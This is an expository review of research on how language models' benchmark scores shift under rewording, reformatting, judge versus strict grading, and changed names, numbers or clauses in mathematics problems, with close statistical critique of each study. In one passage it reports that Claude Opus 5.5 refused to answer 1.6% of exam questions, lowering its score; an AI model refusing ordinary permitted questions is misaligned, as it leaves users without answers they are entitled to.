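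On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates. With the judge instead of likelihood scoring, the average correlation between the rankings of the four open-weight models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

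Programs can grade well too. On the MATH benchmark, a program that used computer algebra to check whether two expressions were equal produced rankings as stable as the judge's. Using the judge also helped with an older model, Llama-2, whose standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8.

Misread replies alone do not explain the likelihood results. Some templates tell the model to begin with a phrase such as "The answer is", so an option letter is an unlikely first word. Likelihood scoring may then measure a choice that the model would never express that way. Switching to a judge changes both how the model answers and how its answer is graded.

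The paper's human grading also shows more instability than its conclusion suggests. Three students graded replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. Only 73% of all the questions had the same result under every template, and only 52% of the GPQA questions did. Hua and colleagues call this minimal variation. Twelve templates give a result many chances to change, so the paper's agreement statistic for GPQA, a kappa of 0.67, is a better guide. It implies that about a third of the variance in correctness arose between templates for the same question.

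### One token or a free answer

The required answer format also affects how sensitive a model appears. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added a single word to the end of 900 questions. The words were polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting at three levels of severity. In the main experiment, seven models had to reply with one token at temperature zero. Of the 35 comparisons between a kind of word and the unchanged question, 24 showed a significant change in accuracy. When the models could answer freely, only 4 did, and chance alone would produce about two.

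A random word added at the end lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 45.9% when it had to answer in one token, but only from 79.4% to 77.7% when it could answer freely. Free answers were more accurate probably because they gave Gemini room to work through the arithmetic, so the smaller drop may come from better reasoning as well as easier grading. These tests compare average accuracy, so they would miss cases where some answers change from right to wrong and as many others change from wrong to right. Adding a word is also a different kind of change from paraphrasing.

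The FormInv results have a similar restriction. Thomas and Thomas asked for exactly "TRUE" or "FALSE" and limited the non-reasoning models to 20 tokens. Some of the systematic flips might disappear if these models could check the statement before answering. But DeepSeek R1 reasoned before answering, and its flip rate was still 18.4%.

### When the strict grade is the right one

A judge can also hide real differences. Suppose it accepts a share e of wrong answers and rejects a share d of right ones, whatever the wording. A model with true accuracy a then gets a measured accuracy of

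(1 − d)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − d − e)a,

so any gap between two wordings shrinks by the factor 1 − d − e. A judge that accepts a fifth of wrong answers turns accuracies of 80% and 60% into 84% and 68%, and a gap of 20 points into one of 16.

In the study by Hua and colleagues, the judge agreed closely with the human graders overall (a kappa of 0.92), but less well on questions about stories (0.67), where the human graders also agreed less with each other. Judges can also be sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models graded ten questions 20 times each with two equivalent sets of instructions, and for several questions the majority verdict depended on the instructions. Ten questions are too few to say how common this is, but an evaluator should at least keep the judge's prompt fixed and check some of its verdicts by hand for every wording.

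In some uses, a badly formatted answer is a real failure. If a payroll program needs a number and the model writes "about fifty", the program may crash, even though a judge would accept the reply. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts it as a failure that Phi-4-Reasoning did not reliably give an extractable final answer on some tasks. The paper keeps the strict score as the official result and uses a more lenient reading only to find out why answers failed.

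Strict grading can still distort a comparison of reasoning ability, because formatting failures vary widely across models and benchmarks. According to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program failed to extract an answer from 97.6% of EuroLLM 1.7B's replies on ARC-Challenge, but from essentially none of Gemma-3 27B's. For Apertus 70B, the failure rate was 0.1% on ARC-Challenge and 21.2% on GPQA.

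An evaluator can tell unstable answers from grading errors by saving every reply and grading it twice, once with a strict grading program and once with a judge model or a person. If a rewording changes both results, the model's answer probably changed. If it changes only the strict result, either the reply was in the wrong format or the program accepts too few valid replies. Checking the reply against the instructions usually shows which.

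## How recent models respond to rewording and reformatting

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing trivial details of a prompt's format, such as spacing and capital letters, could move accuracy on one task by up to 76 points, a figure Faghih and colleagues still cite. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) called for evaluating models with many prompts instead of one, because paraphrasing the instructions could change which of two models scored higher, as Kostić and colleagues recount. The models in both studies are now old, and the way programs graded the replies may explain part of the effect. Newer studies mostly find much smaller changes in accuracy.

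### Small drops and many changed answers

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models, the strongest of them from 2024. On average, a model chose the same option in all six wordings for 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, 28 of the models did better on the original wording than on the paraphrases, and only one did worse.

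It is less clear how far the scores fell. The paper gives an average accuracy of 54% on the paraphrases. The originals average 59% if every benchmark counts equally and 55% if every question does, so the drop could be about five points or about one. The evidence that the paraphrases kept their meaning is also weak. Lunardi and colleagues point out that models gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of paraphrases grew, but this would happen with any texts, because adding one can't reduce the number of distinct answers.

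Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more carefully and let the models answer freely. A question has mixed results if at least two of its wordings lead to different results. On the two factual sets, declining to answer and answering wrongly count as different results. Here are the results for GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the study on factual questions.

| | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, all wordings | Questions with mixed results |
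|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

Accuracy hardly moved on the obscure facts, yet almost a third of those questions had mixed results.

The arithmetic results are suspiciously uniform. All 13 models, from Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, lost between 3 and 6 points, and the five steadiest all had mixed results on 15% to 17% of the questions. Faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern because they affect every model alike. Human annotators agreed with the team's filter on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, so a few per cent of the paraphrases may be faulty. With 8.4 paraphrases per question, a fault rate of only 2% would leave 16% of the questions with at least one faulty paraphrase.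 The team reports that stricter checks left its conclusions unchanged, but faulty paraphrases could still explain much of the strongest models' mixed results.

The synonym test by Kostić and colleagues shows the same pattern. All 18 models that scored above 60% on MMLU lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points, even though it had chosen the synonyms itself. Some of the rewritten questions, like the one about the "ladder of necessities", had probably become harder for everyone. Scores fell less on SQuAD, a reading test in which the model has to find the answer in a passage. The rewriting left the answer text unchanged there, and synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points and restructured sentences by 2.7. On AMEGA, which tests free-text answers about clinical cases, synonyms lowered scores by 1.25 points out of 50 and restructuring by 0.5.

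Wasi, Khan and colleagues report far lower consistency in *InvariantBench*, which tested 15 models on 1,200 problems in four equivalent forms. Changing the form lowered the accuracy of strong models by 1% to 5% and of smaller ones by more than 10 points. But most models were fully consistent on fewer than 5% of the problems, and the best on a little over 48%, compared with 98% for people.

Those consistency figures are hard to interpret without the models' accuracy. A model that is fully consistent on under 5% of problems must make at least one mistake on each of the others. Even if it gets only one answer in four wrong on those, its accuracy can't be above 76%, and if its errors are independent, its accuracy would be below 47%. So either the problems were hard for most of the models in any form, or full consistency required more than giving the same answer four times. Either way, the 5%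 is not a measure of sensitivity to form.

When a model answers a question correctly in at least one wording, Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that it has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. So they had seven models write their own paraphrases of each SimpleQA question before answering. Six of the seven then gave more right answers, but five of those six also gave many more wrong ones, because they declined less often. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9% to 12%, and its wrong answers from 40% to 68%. Only GPT-4.1 gave more right answers (41.8%, up from 39.4%) with almost no increase in wrong ones.

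### Whether rankings survive paraphrase

Lunardi and colleagues conclude that rankings of models are fairly stable under paraphrase, while Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards brittle. Their numbers are actually close. Both teams use Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. Lunardi and colleagues found values above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Kostić and colleagues found these:

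| | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Restructured sentences | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.87 among 23 models means about 16 of the 253 pairs swapped order. A τ of 0.9 among 34 models, which counts as stable, means about 28 of 561 pairs did. The table as a whole therefore changes little, even though many neighbouring models swap places. This fits the earlier finding by Romanou and colleagues that a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases, since one swap is enough to count as a change.

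The number of model pairs that swap places depends heavily on how far apart their scores were at the start. Lunardi and colleagues' models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so most pairs had little chance of swapping. On MMLU, the synonyms lowered almost every competent model's score by a similar amount, which preserves their order. Kostić and colleagues suggest that SQuAD and AMEGA rankings are less stable because the tasks are more complex, but the scores there are also closer together. In their SQuAD example, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th place when synonyms replaced the original words. On the score that gives credit for similar answers, the four models that overtook it had started less than half a point behind and finished at most half a point ahead.

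A new sample of 1,000 questions could easily reorder models that close in score, even with the original wording. Neither study compares the rank swaps seen after paraphrasing with those seen after drawing new questions, so we can't tell how many are due to wording. The original wording is good enough for choosing between a model that scores 60% and one that scores 80%, but not between two models a point apart.

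### Whether larger models are steadier

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, report that smaller models can be more robust than larger ones. They gave seven open-weight models 19 science and mathematics problems, each in its original form and seven rewritten ones. They scored each reply by the embedding similarity between it and a reference solution, and called it stable if the score moved by less than 0.05 from the score for the original. The table shows the share of stable replies for the three families with two sizes. B stands for billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

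| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 (70B and 405B) | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 (30B and 235B) | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | 27.0% | 64.5% |

The larger model is steadier in two of the three families, which contradicts the paper's headline. However, when stability is measured by the average size of the change in score, the smaller model is steadier in two of the three. The paper also says that the larger gpt-oss is less stable than the smaller one on several measures, but in its own table the larger one is more stable on all three measures.

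None of this is strong evidence either way. A solution that ends in "45 metres" is almost as similar to the reference as one that ends in "54 metres", so a changed answer barely affects the score. The researchers ran each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, so chance also affected the scores. They also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, and models that reason at length, such as gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1, may often have reached that limit before finishing.

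Kostić and colleagues found that size had opposite effects on different benchmarks. On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy when words were replaced with synonyms (a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of size). On SQuAD and AMEGA, they lost less (correlations of −0.47 and −0.67). The MMLU result is largely a floor effect. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, so its accuracy could hardly fall further.

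Dividing each drop by the model's margin over guessing corrects for this. Qwen3 4B then loses 24% of its margin and Qwen3 235B loses 16%. Llama 3.2 3B loses 21% and Llama 3.3 70B loses 17%. The Gemma 3 models lose 18% or 19% at every size from 4B to 27B. On this measure, large models no longer look more fragile than small ones. The larger Qwen3 and Llama models are somewhat steadier, and size makes almost no difference for Gemma 3.

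The weakest models can also appear very consistent. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models the more accurate ones were more consistent (0.79). They could not fully explain why the most consistent small models were also the most often wrong. Their accuracy table suggests that some of these models may always pick the same option number, so paraphrasing never changes their answer. The six weakest models, all small, have almost identical scores on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, as they would if they always picked the same option number.

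The cleanest evidence comes from Faghih and colleagues, who tested six sizes of Qwen 3. These are the results on school arithmetic.

| Parameters | Accuracy, all wordings | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 58% | 48% |
| 1.7B | 77% | 32% |
| 4B | 86% | 23% |
| 8B | 87% | 21% |
| 14B | 89% | 17% |
| 32B | 89% | 16% |

Larger models are steadier here, but steadiness and accuracy improve together, and both level off at about 14B parameters. At every size, the share of questions with mixed results is 1.1 to 1.6 times the error rate. So the larger models seem to be steadier because they make fewer mistakes, and there is no sign that their remaining mistakes depend less on wording. The trend is less consistent on other tasks. On TruthfulQA, for example, the 4B model was the least steady of the six.

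Qwen 3 was more accurate and more consistent when it reasoned at length before answering. Lunardi and colleagues, however, found that asking older models to reason step by step reduced their consistency by about 7%. The results probably differ because many of those older models produced faulty reasoning, whereas Qwen 3's developers trained it to reason at length.

### Humanity's First Exam

All of these studies predate the leading models of late 2026. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after the team had finished collecting its 544 prompts. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three variants. The 85.8% given in the first section for the top five models is their average score on whole families.

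To compute that score, the team ran each prompt six times. Let c₁ to c₄ be the number of right answers, out of six, to the four prompts in a family. The family's score is

C(c₁,4)/15 × C(c₂,4)/15 × C(c₃,4)/15 × C(c₄,4)/15,

where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from the c right ones, and 15 is the number of ways to choose four from all six. This is the probability that, if one picks four runs of each prompt at random, all sixteen are right. A model's score is the average over the 136 families.

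The score is strict. If a model gets 23 of a family's 24 runs right, that family scores C(5,4)/15, or one third. Two wrong answers to the same prompt reduce the family's score to one fifteenth, and three reduce it to zero.

As with all-variants accuracy, the size of the drop from single-try accuracy depends on how the errors cluster. The table compares the observed scores with two baselines. In the first, all sixteen runs are independent, so the expected score is the single-try accuracy to the power of 16. In the second, which Kelly and colleagues use, the model may fail the same prompt repeatedly, but failing one prompt doesn't change its chance of failing the other three. The expected score is then the average chance of getting all four runs of a prompt right, to the power of 4.

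| Model | Right on a single try | Expected, independent runs | Expected, independent prompts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
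| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 7.7% | 18.6% |

If runs were independent, the top five models would average 60%, below the observed 85.8%. Their errors recur on the same prompts, so most are not random. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs.

If results on the four prompts were independent, the top five models would average 83.3%, only 2.5 points below their actual score. A model that fails one prompt is therefore only slightly more likely to fail the others in the family. Kelly and colleagues take this to mean that the models have the skill but apply it unreliably. It could also mean that the four prompts have little more in common than prompts from different families. Either way, the fall from 97% to 86% is close to what four unrelated prompts would produce, so it isn't evidence that changing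 the question caused the errors. The 12 best models also did about equally well on originals and variants, differing by at most 4.5 points.

Different models often fail the same prompt. In one family of prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It had 78 wrong runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. Under Thomas and Thomas's audit rule, a variant like this would go back to human readers. Kelly and colleagues' reviewers found nothing wrong with it, but people were tested only on the original questions, so nobody knows whether they would find this variant easy.

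People taking the exam with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the team had removed every question that fewer than three out of four people could solve. If errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get four prompts right in a row 68% of the time. The five leading models did better than that over sixteen runs.

The way the team selected questions limits the exam as a test of invariance. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it in four tries, and a variant only if at least one of seven models did. They also dropped six questions because they could not write four variants that made a model fail, and models may have been most robust on those questions.

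The variants can also change the content of the question and its answer. In one family, the original asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants ask for the colours of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, all the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonant of every word on a whiteboard. All four prompts have different pictures and different correct answers. A family like this tests one skill, reading the colours of letters, through different questions, so a model that fails one prompt has not changed its answer to the same question.

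The exam is also largely a test of vision. Of the 136 families, 79 include images, and misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the text-only families and between 64% and 89% on those with images.

The smallest models did worst, but size mattered less among the larger ones. The mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon beat Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 (63.0% against 67.6%), largely because Opus refused to answer 1.6% of the time and refusals count as failures.

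### Which changes still matter

Typing errors and formatting changes mainly affect small or older models. In Golsefid's study, they barely affected o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, while typing errors badly hurt Phi-4-mini's performance. Restructuring sentences lowers strong models' scores too, but usually by only about 2 points on MMLU, as with GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the study by Kostić and colleagues. Small models also make most of the errors in simple text procedures, such as reordering a list. In Kelly and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers, the smallest models made 111 of 132 such errors. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one.

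Replacing words with synonyms still lowers the scores of strong models. GPT-5 mini lost 9.3 points on MMLU and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 8.8, although an unknown part of each drop is due to questions that the replacements damaged.

Logical restatement is more likely to be a real weakness. In Gu and Chen's tests, negation caused far more inconsistency than ordinary rewording, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on had trouble mainly with quantifiers such as "all" and "some". *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) replaces steps in logic problems with equivalent ones and reports substantial drops in accuracy even for advanced models.

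Adding material that suggests a different answer also has a large effect. All seven models in the study by de Zarzà and colleagues did worse when the problem came with a contrasting scenario or a common misconception, though the researchers acknowledge that these additions don't strictly preserve the problem's meaning. Conflicting instructions had a similar effect in Golsefid's study.

Models also sometimes keep an answer when they should change it. In about 8% of the wrong runs on Humanity's First Exam, the model either accepted a false premise or gave the standard answer to a well-known puzzle even though the key detail was different.

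A strong model's consistency also depends on how much it reasons before answering. Lowering reasoning effort from high to low cut Gemini 4 Carbon's family score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra's from 98.3% to 57.2%, but hardly changed Gemini 4 Neon's. On vision tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Evaluators should therefore test a model at the effort setting its users will have, since results at the highest setting may not carry over.

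## Changing names, numbers and clauses in mathematics problems

A paraphrase has to keep a question's numbers, but an evaluator can also change the numbers in a mathematics problem, as long as a formula gives the new answer. One problem can then yield thousands of versions that are unlikely to be in any model's training data, each with a reliable answer.

### Turning a word problem into a template

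A template is a problem with slots for names and numbers, a list of permitted values for each slot, conditions that keep the problem sensible, and a formula for the answer. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one about cooking. Slightly reworded, it reads:

[Name] peels *a* [food] per minute and fries them in batches of *b*, which take *t* minutes each. How many minutes does she need to peel and fry *n* [food]?

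The answer is n/a + (n/b) × t. In the template, a is a whole number from 4 to 15, b is a multiple of 5 from 20 to 50, t is a whole number from 5 to 20, and n is a multiple of 10 from 60 to 200. Both a and b must divide n exactly.

If Claire peels 6 shrimps a minute and fries 30 at a time in 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take her

90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 15 + 30 = 45 minutes.

If Sarah peels 8 onions a minute and fries 40 at a time in 7 minutes, 160 onions take her

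160/8 + (160/40) × 7 = 20 + 28 = 48 minutes.

The conditions keep the answers whole and also exclude combinations of numbers for which the formula gives the wrong answer. With 100 shrimps and batches of 30, the formula would count three and a third batches, but a cook would fry a smaller fourth batch for the full ten minutes. A model that counted four batches would be marked wrong for a correct answer. Only about 2,100 of the 20,000 possible combinations of numbers satisfy both conditions.

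### Same answer, same method, new method

| Change to Claire's problem | Correct answer | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| New names: Sarah fries onions, with the old numbers | 45 | The answer |
| New numbers: 8, 40, 7 and 160 | 48 | The method |
| New condition: she peels the next batch while one is frying | 35 | Possibly nothing |

In the last row, Claire peels the first 30 shrimps in 5 minutes and then fries three batches in 30 minutes, so the old formula no longer applies. Some new conditions leave the method unchanged, and an irrelevant one leaves the answer unchanged too.

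Only a change that leaves the correct answer the same tests invariance. A change that keeps the method but alters the answer, such as new numbers, tests whether the model adjusts its answer to fit the new question, so the evaluator has to mark each version against its own key. If a model fails when only the names change, harder arithmetic can't be the reason, because the sums are the same. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a new condition may make the whole problem harder.

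### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates. They filled each template 50 times to create 50 test sets of 100 problems. They checked that the original values met each template's conditions and produced the original answer, and they read ten random versions of each template. They also reviewed again any question that fewer than two models got right.

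They tested 25 models, from small open-weight ones to OpenAI's o1-preview. These are the results for five of them, in per cent.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One more step | Two more steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
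| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

"More steps" means one or two extra clauses that are needed for the solution. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. One extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces it to $18.

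Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, scores stayed close to those on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more. The researchers suggested that the models were reproducing steps from similar problems in their training data rather than reasoning.

### Chance and harder arithmetic

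A score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03,

or 3 points, so 95% of such scores should fall between about 84% and 96%. The best and worst of 50 scores typically differ by about four and a half standard deviations, in this case 13 or 14 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, used this kind of calculation to argue that the spread in GSM-Symbolic is unsurprising. For Gemma 2 9B, which averaged 79%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 18 points, more than the actual one.

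The actual gap is smaller because all 50 sets use the same templates, and a template that a model always solves or always fails adds nothing to the spread. Still, a model that solved either every version of a template or none would score the same on all 50 sets. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which implies that about 54% of the variance in its correctness was between versions of the same template (100 × 0.030² divided by 0.79 × 0.21). So it often solved one version and failed another. Occasional arithmetic slips would also cause this, so the spread is weak evidence of whether a model reasons.

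The drop from the original problems is also uncertain, because the original score comes from a single set of 100 problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated this score as exact in their test and found a significant drop for most models. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for its uncertainty and found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

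Ivanova and colleagues had only total scores, so their test could not match each original problem with its new versions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and used a regression that gives each template its own difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one, so some of the drops are probably real.

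But the new problems also contain larger numbers. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original problem has 62 toys, while the new versions have at least 100. Using a separate addition test, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges that include the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's full 5.9-point drop on the benchmark, although it comes from one template. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

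Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers are larger across the benchmark. They measured the size of a problem's numbers by adding their base-10 logarithms, which gives 5.2 for Claire's problem and 5.6 for Sarah's. After they controlled for number size, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This doesn't prove that larger numbers caused the whole drop in those four, because adding a second factor to a regression can also make the estimate of the first less precise. But when the models wrote a short program to do the calculation, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect.

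The results for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B fit the original explanation best. Both models did significantly worse on the new versions only when the prompt contained the standard GSM8K worked examples, and the size of the numbers did not explain the drop. Długosz and colleagues see this as a sign of learnt patterns, though they can't rule out sensitivity to the prompt's format.

Arithmetic explains less of the drop in accuracy on problems with extra steps. Ivanova and colleagues point out that every step is another chance to make a mistake. But if each step had the same chance of success, the second extra clause would lower accuracy slightly less than the first. Gemma's accuracy fell 11 points with the first and another 26 with the second, so the second clauses, such as the percentage discount on the phone bill, were probably harder in some other way.

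Testing with random values can also make a model look too reliable, because the sample may miss values that cause errors. Mondorf and colleagues searched for such values by changing one slot at a time and keeping the versions in which the model's reply differed most from its replies to versions it had solved. On models from 2024, this search produced performance drops up to five times as large as random values did. Like Chen and colleagues' search for bad premise orders, it shows that failures exist but does not measure how often users would encounter them.

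### The irrelevant clause

The largest drops in accuracy in GSM-Symbolic came from adding one clause irrelevant to the answer. Phi-3-mini lost more than 65 points. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185.

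Ivanova and colleagues confirmed for all 25 models that these drops are far too large to be due to chance. The extra text alone can't explain them either, since GPT-4o scored 88.0% with two added clauses that were needed to solve the problem, but 63.1% with one that was irrelevant.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. They took pairs of problems that differed by one step and copied the model's internal state from one problem into the other, one layer at a time. They concluded that, between layers 22 and 36, the model plans which operations to perform, and only then fills in the numbers. They traced the failures on problems with irrelevant clauses to this planning stage. Strengthening a small set of components that counteract the wrong plan corrected 51% of these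 failures.

So the model's error is subtracting the five kiwis, not getting the arithmetic wrong. But a person who thought the clause was meant to matter would also subtract them, and some of the clauses invite that reading. Another of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The donation doesn't affect the answer in the key, but a reader might reasonably wonder why the question mentions it.

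*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun from March 2026, tested how much it matters whether the added clauses are truly irrelevant. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones in the same style. On these, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by amounts similar to the original drops. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On those 117, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points.

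A sample of 117 questions is too small to rule out a loss of a few points, but it does rule out a loss of 30. A bigger concern is that a language model chose which clauses to keep, and it may have rejected the ones that mislead other models. Some of the rejected clauses do change the problem, such as one saying that three of a player's baskets were worth two points instead of three. Others seem not to change it, such as one that mentions last month's sale price. A second, more lenient judge kept 36% of the clauses, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. Golsefid also found that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost no accuracy when irrelevant sentences were added.

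### Changes that defeat the old method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares changes that let the original solution method still work with small edits that make it useless. Twelve doctoral students wrote one version of each kind for each of 279 of the hardest competition problems in MATH. They changed as little text as possible and made sure both versions had new answers. The table gives accuracy for four of the 18 models.

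| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Most models lost little accuracy under same-method changes, and most of that loss came from problems in MATH's training set. In the most extreme case, MetaMath 13B solved 32% of the original training problems but 7% of their same-method versions. On test problems, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the same-method versions. It had probably memorised many of the training problems.

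The new-method versions are harder, so lower scores on them partly reflect ability. But a model can also fail because it doesn't notice the change. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that those three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 runs of three seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the new version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit between the first and the third. Of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices, 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36.

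Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. But it solved the problem in 10 of 20 attempts, so it was capable of solving it. In three of the ten failures, it used the old condition. Another new version requires only the smallest integer that satisfies an equation, where the original required all of them. o1-mini solved it in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, it found the right number but listed other solutions too, as if the question had not changed.

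Huang and colleagues read 20 failures each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They attributed 8 of o1-mini's failures (40%) and 5 of Claude's (25%) to memorised methods or assumptions. These samples are small, so the true shares could be very different. Checking whether a model repeats its answer to the easier version would miss many such failures, because these repeats made up less than a tenth of the errors for 15 of the 18 models.

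Showing a model the original problem with its solution helped on versions that could be solved by the same method. On versions that needed a new method, it fixed some failures but turned many right answers wrong, and most models gained less than five points. If the failures came only from a lack of knowledge, a correct solution to a related problem should rarely have made a model's answers worse.

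### Flips from new names and number formats

*Fragile Reasoning* tested the mildest changes, neither of which alters the correct answer. Of its 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, 341 change the names and 336 change the number format, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". The study also examined the internal workings of the three small models it tested.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
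| Flips, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Average layer where predictions first differ, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| The same, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Flips undone by copying internal state from the original | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The flip rates are suspiciously high. The paper divides flips by all pairs, as its counts show, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in the number-format pairs. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 40% and 56% on GSM8K for the versions of this model released just before and after it. The number-format pairs may have been unusually easy, or there may have been grading errors. The prompt asked for the answer after a row of hash signs, and a model that has just read "5 dollars" may be more likely to write "18 dollars"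 there, which a strict grading program could misread.

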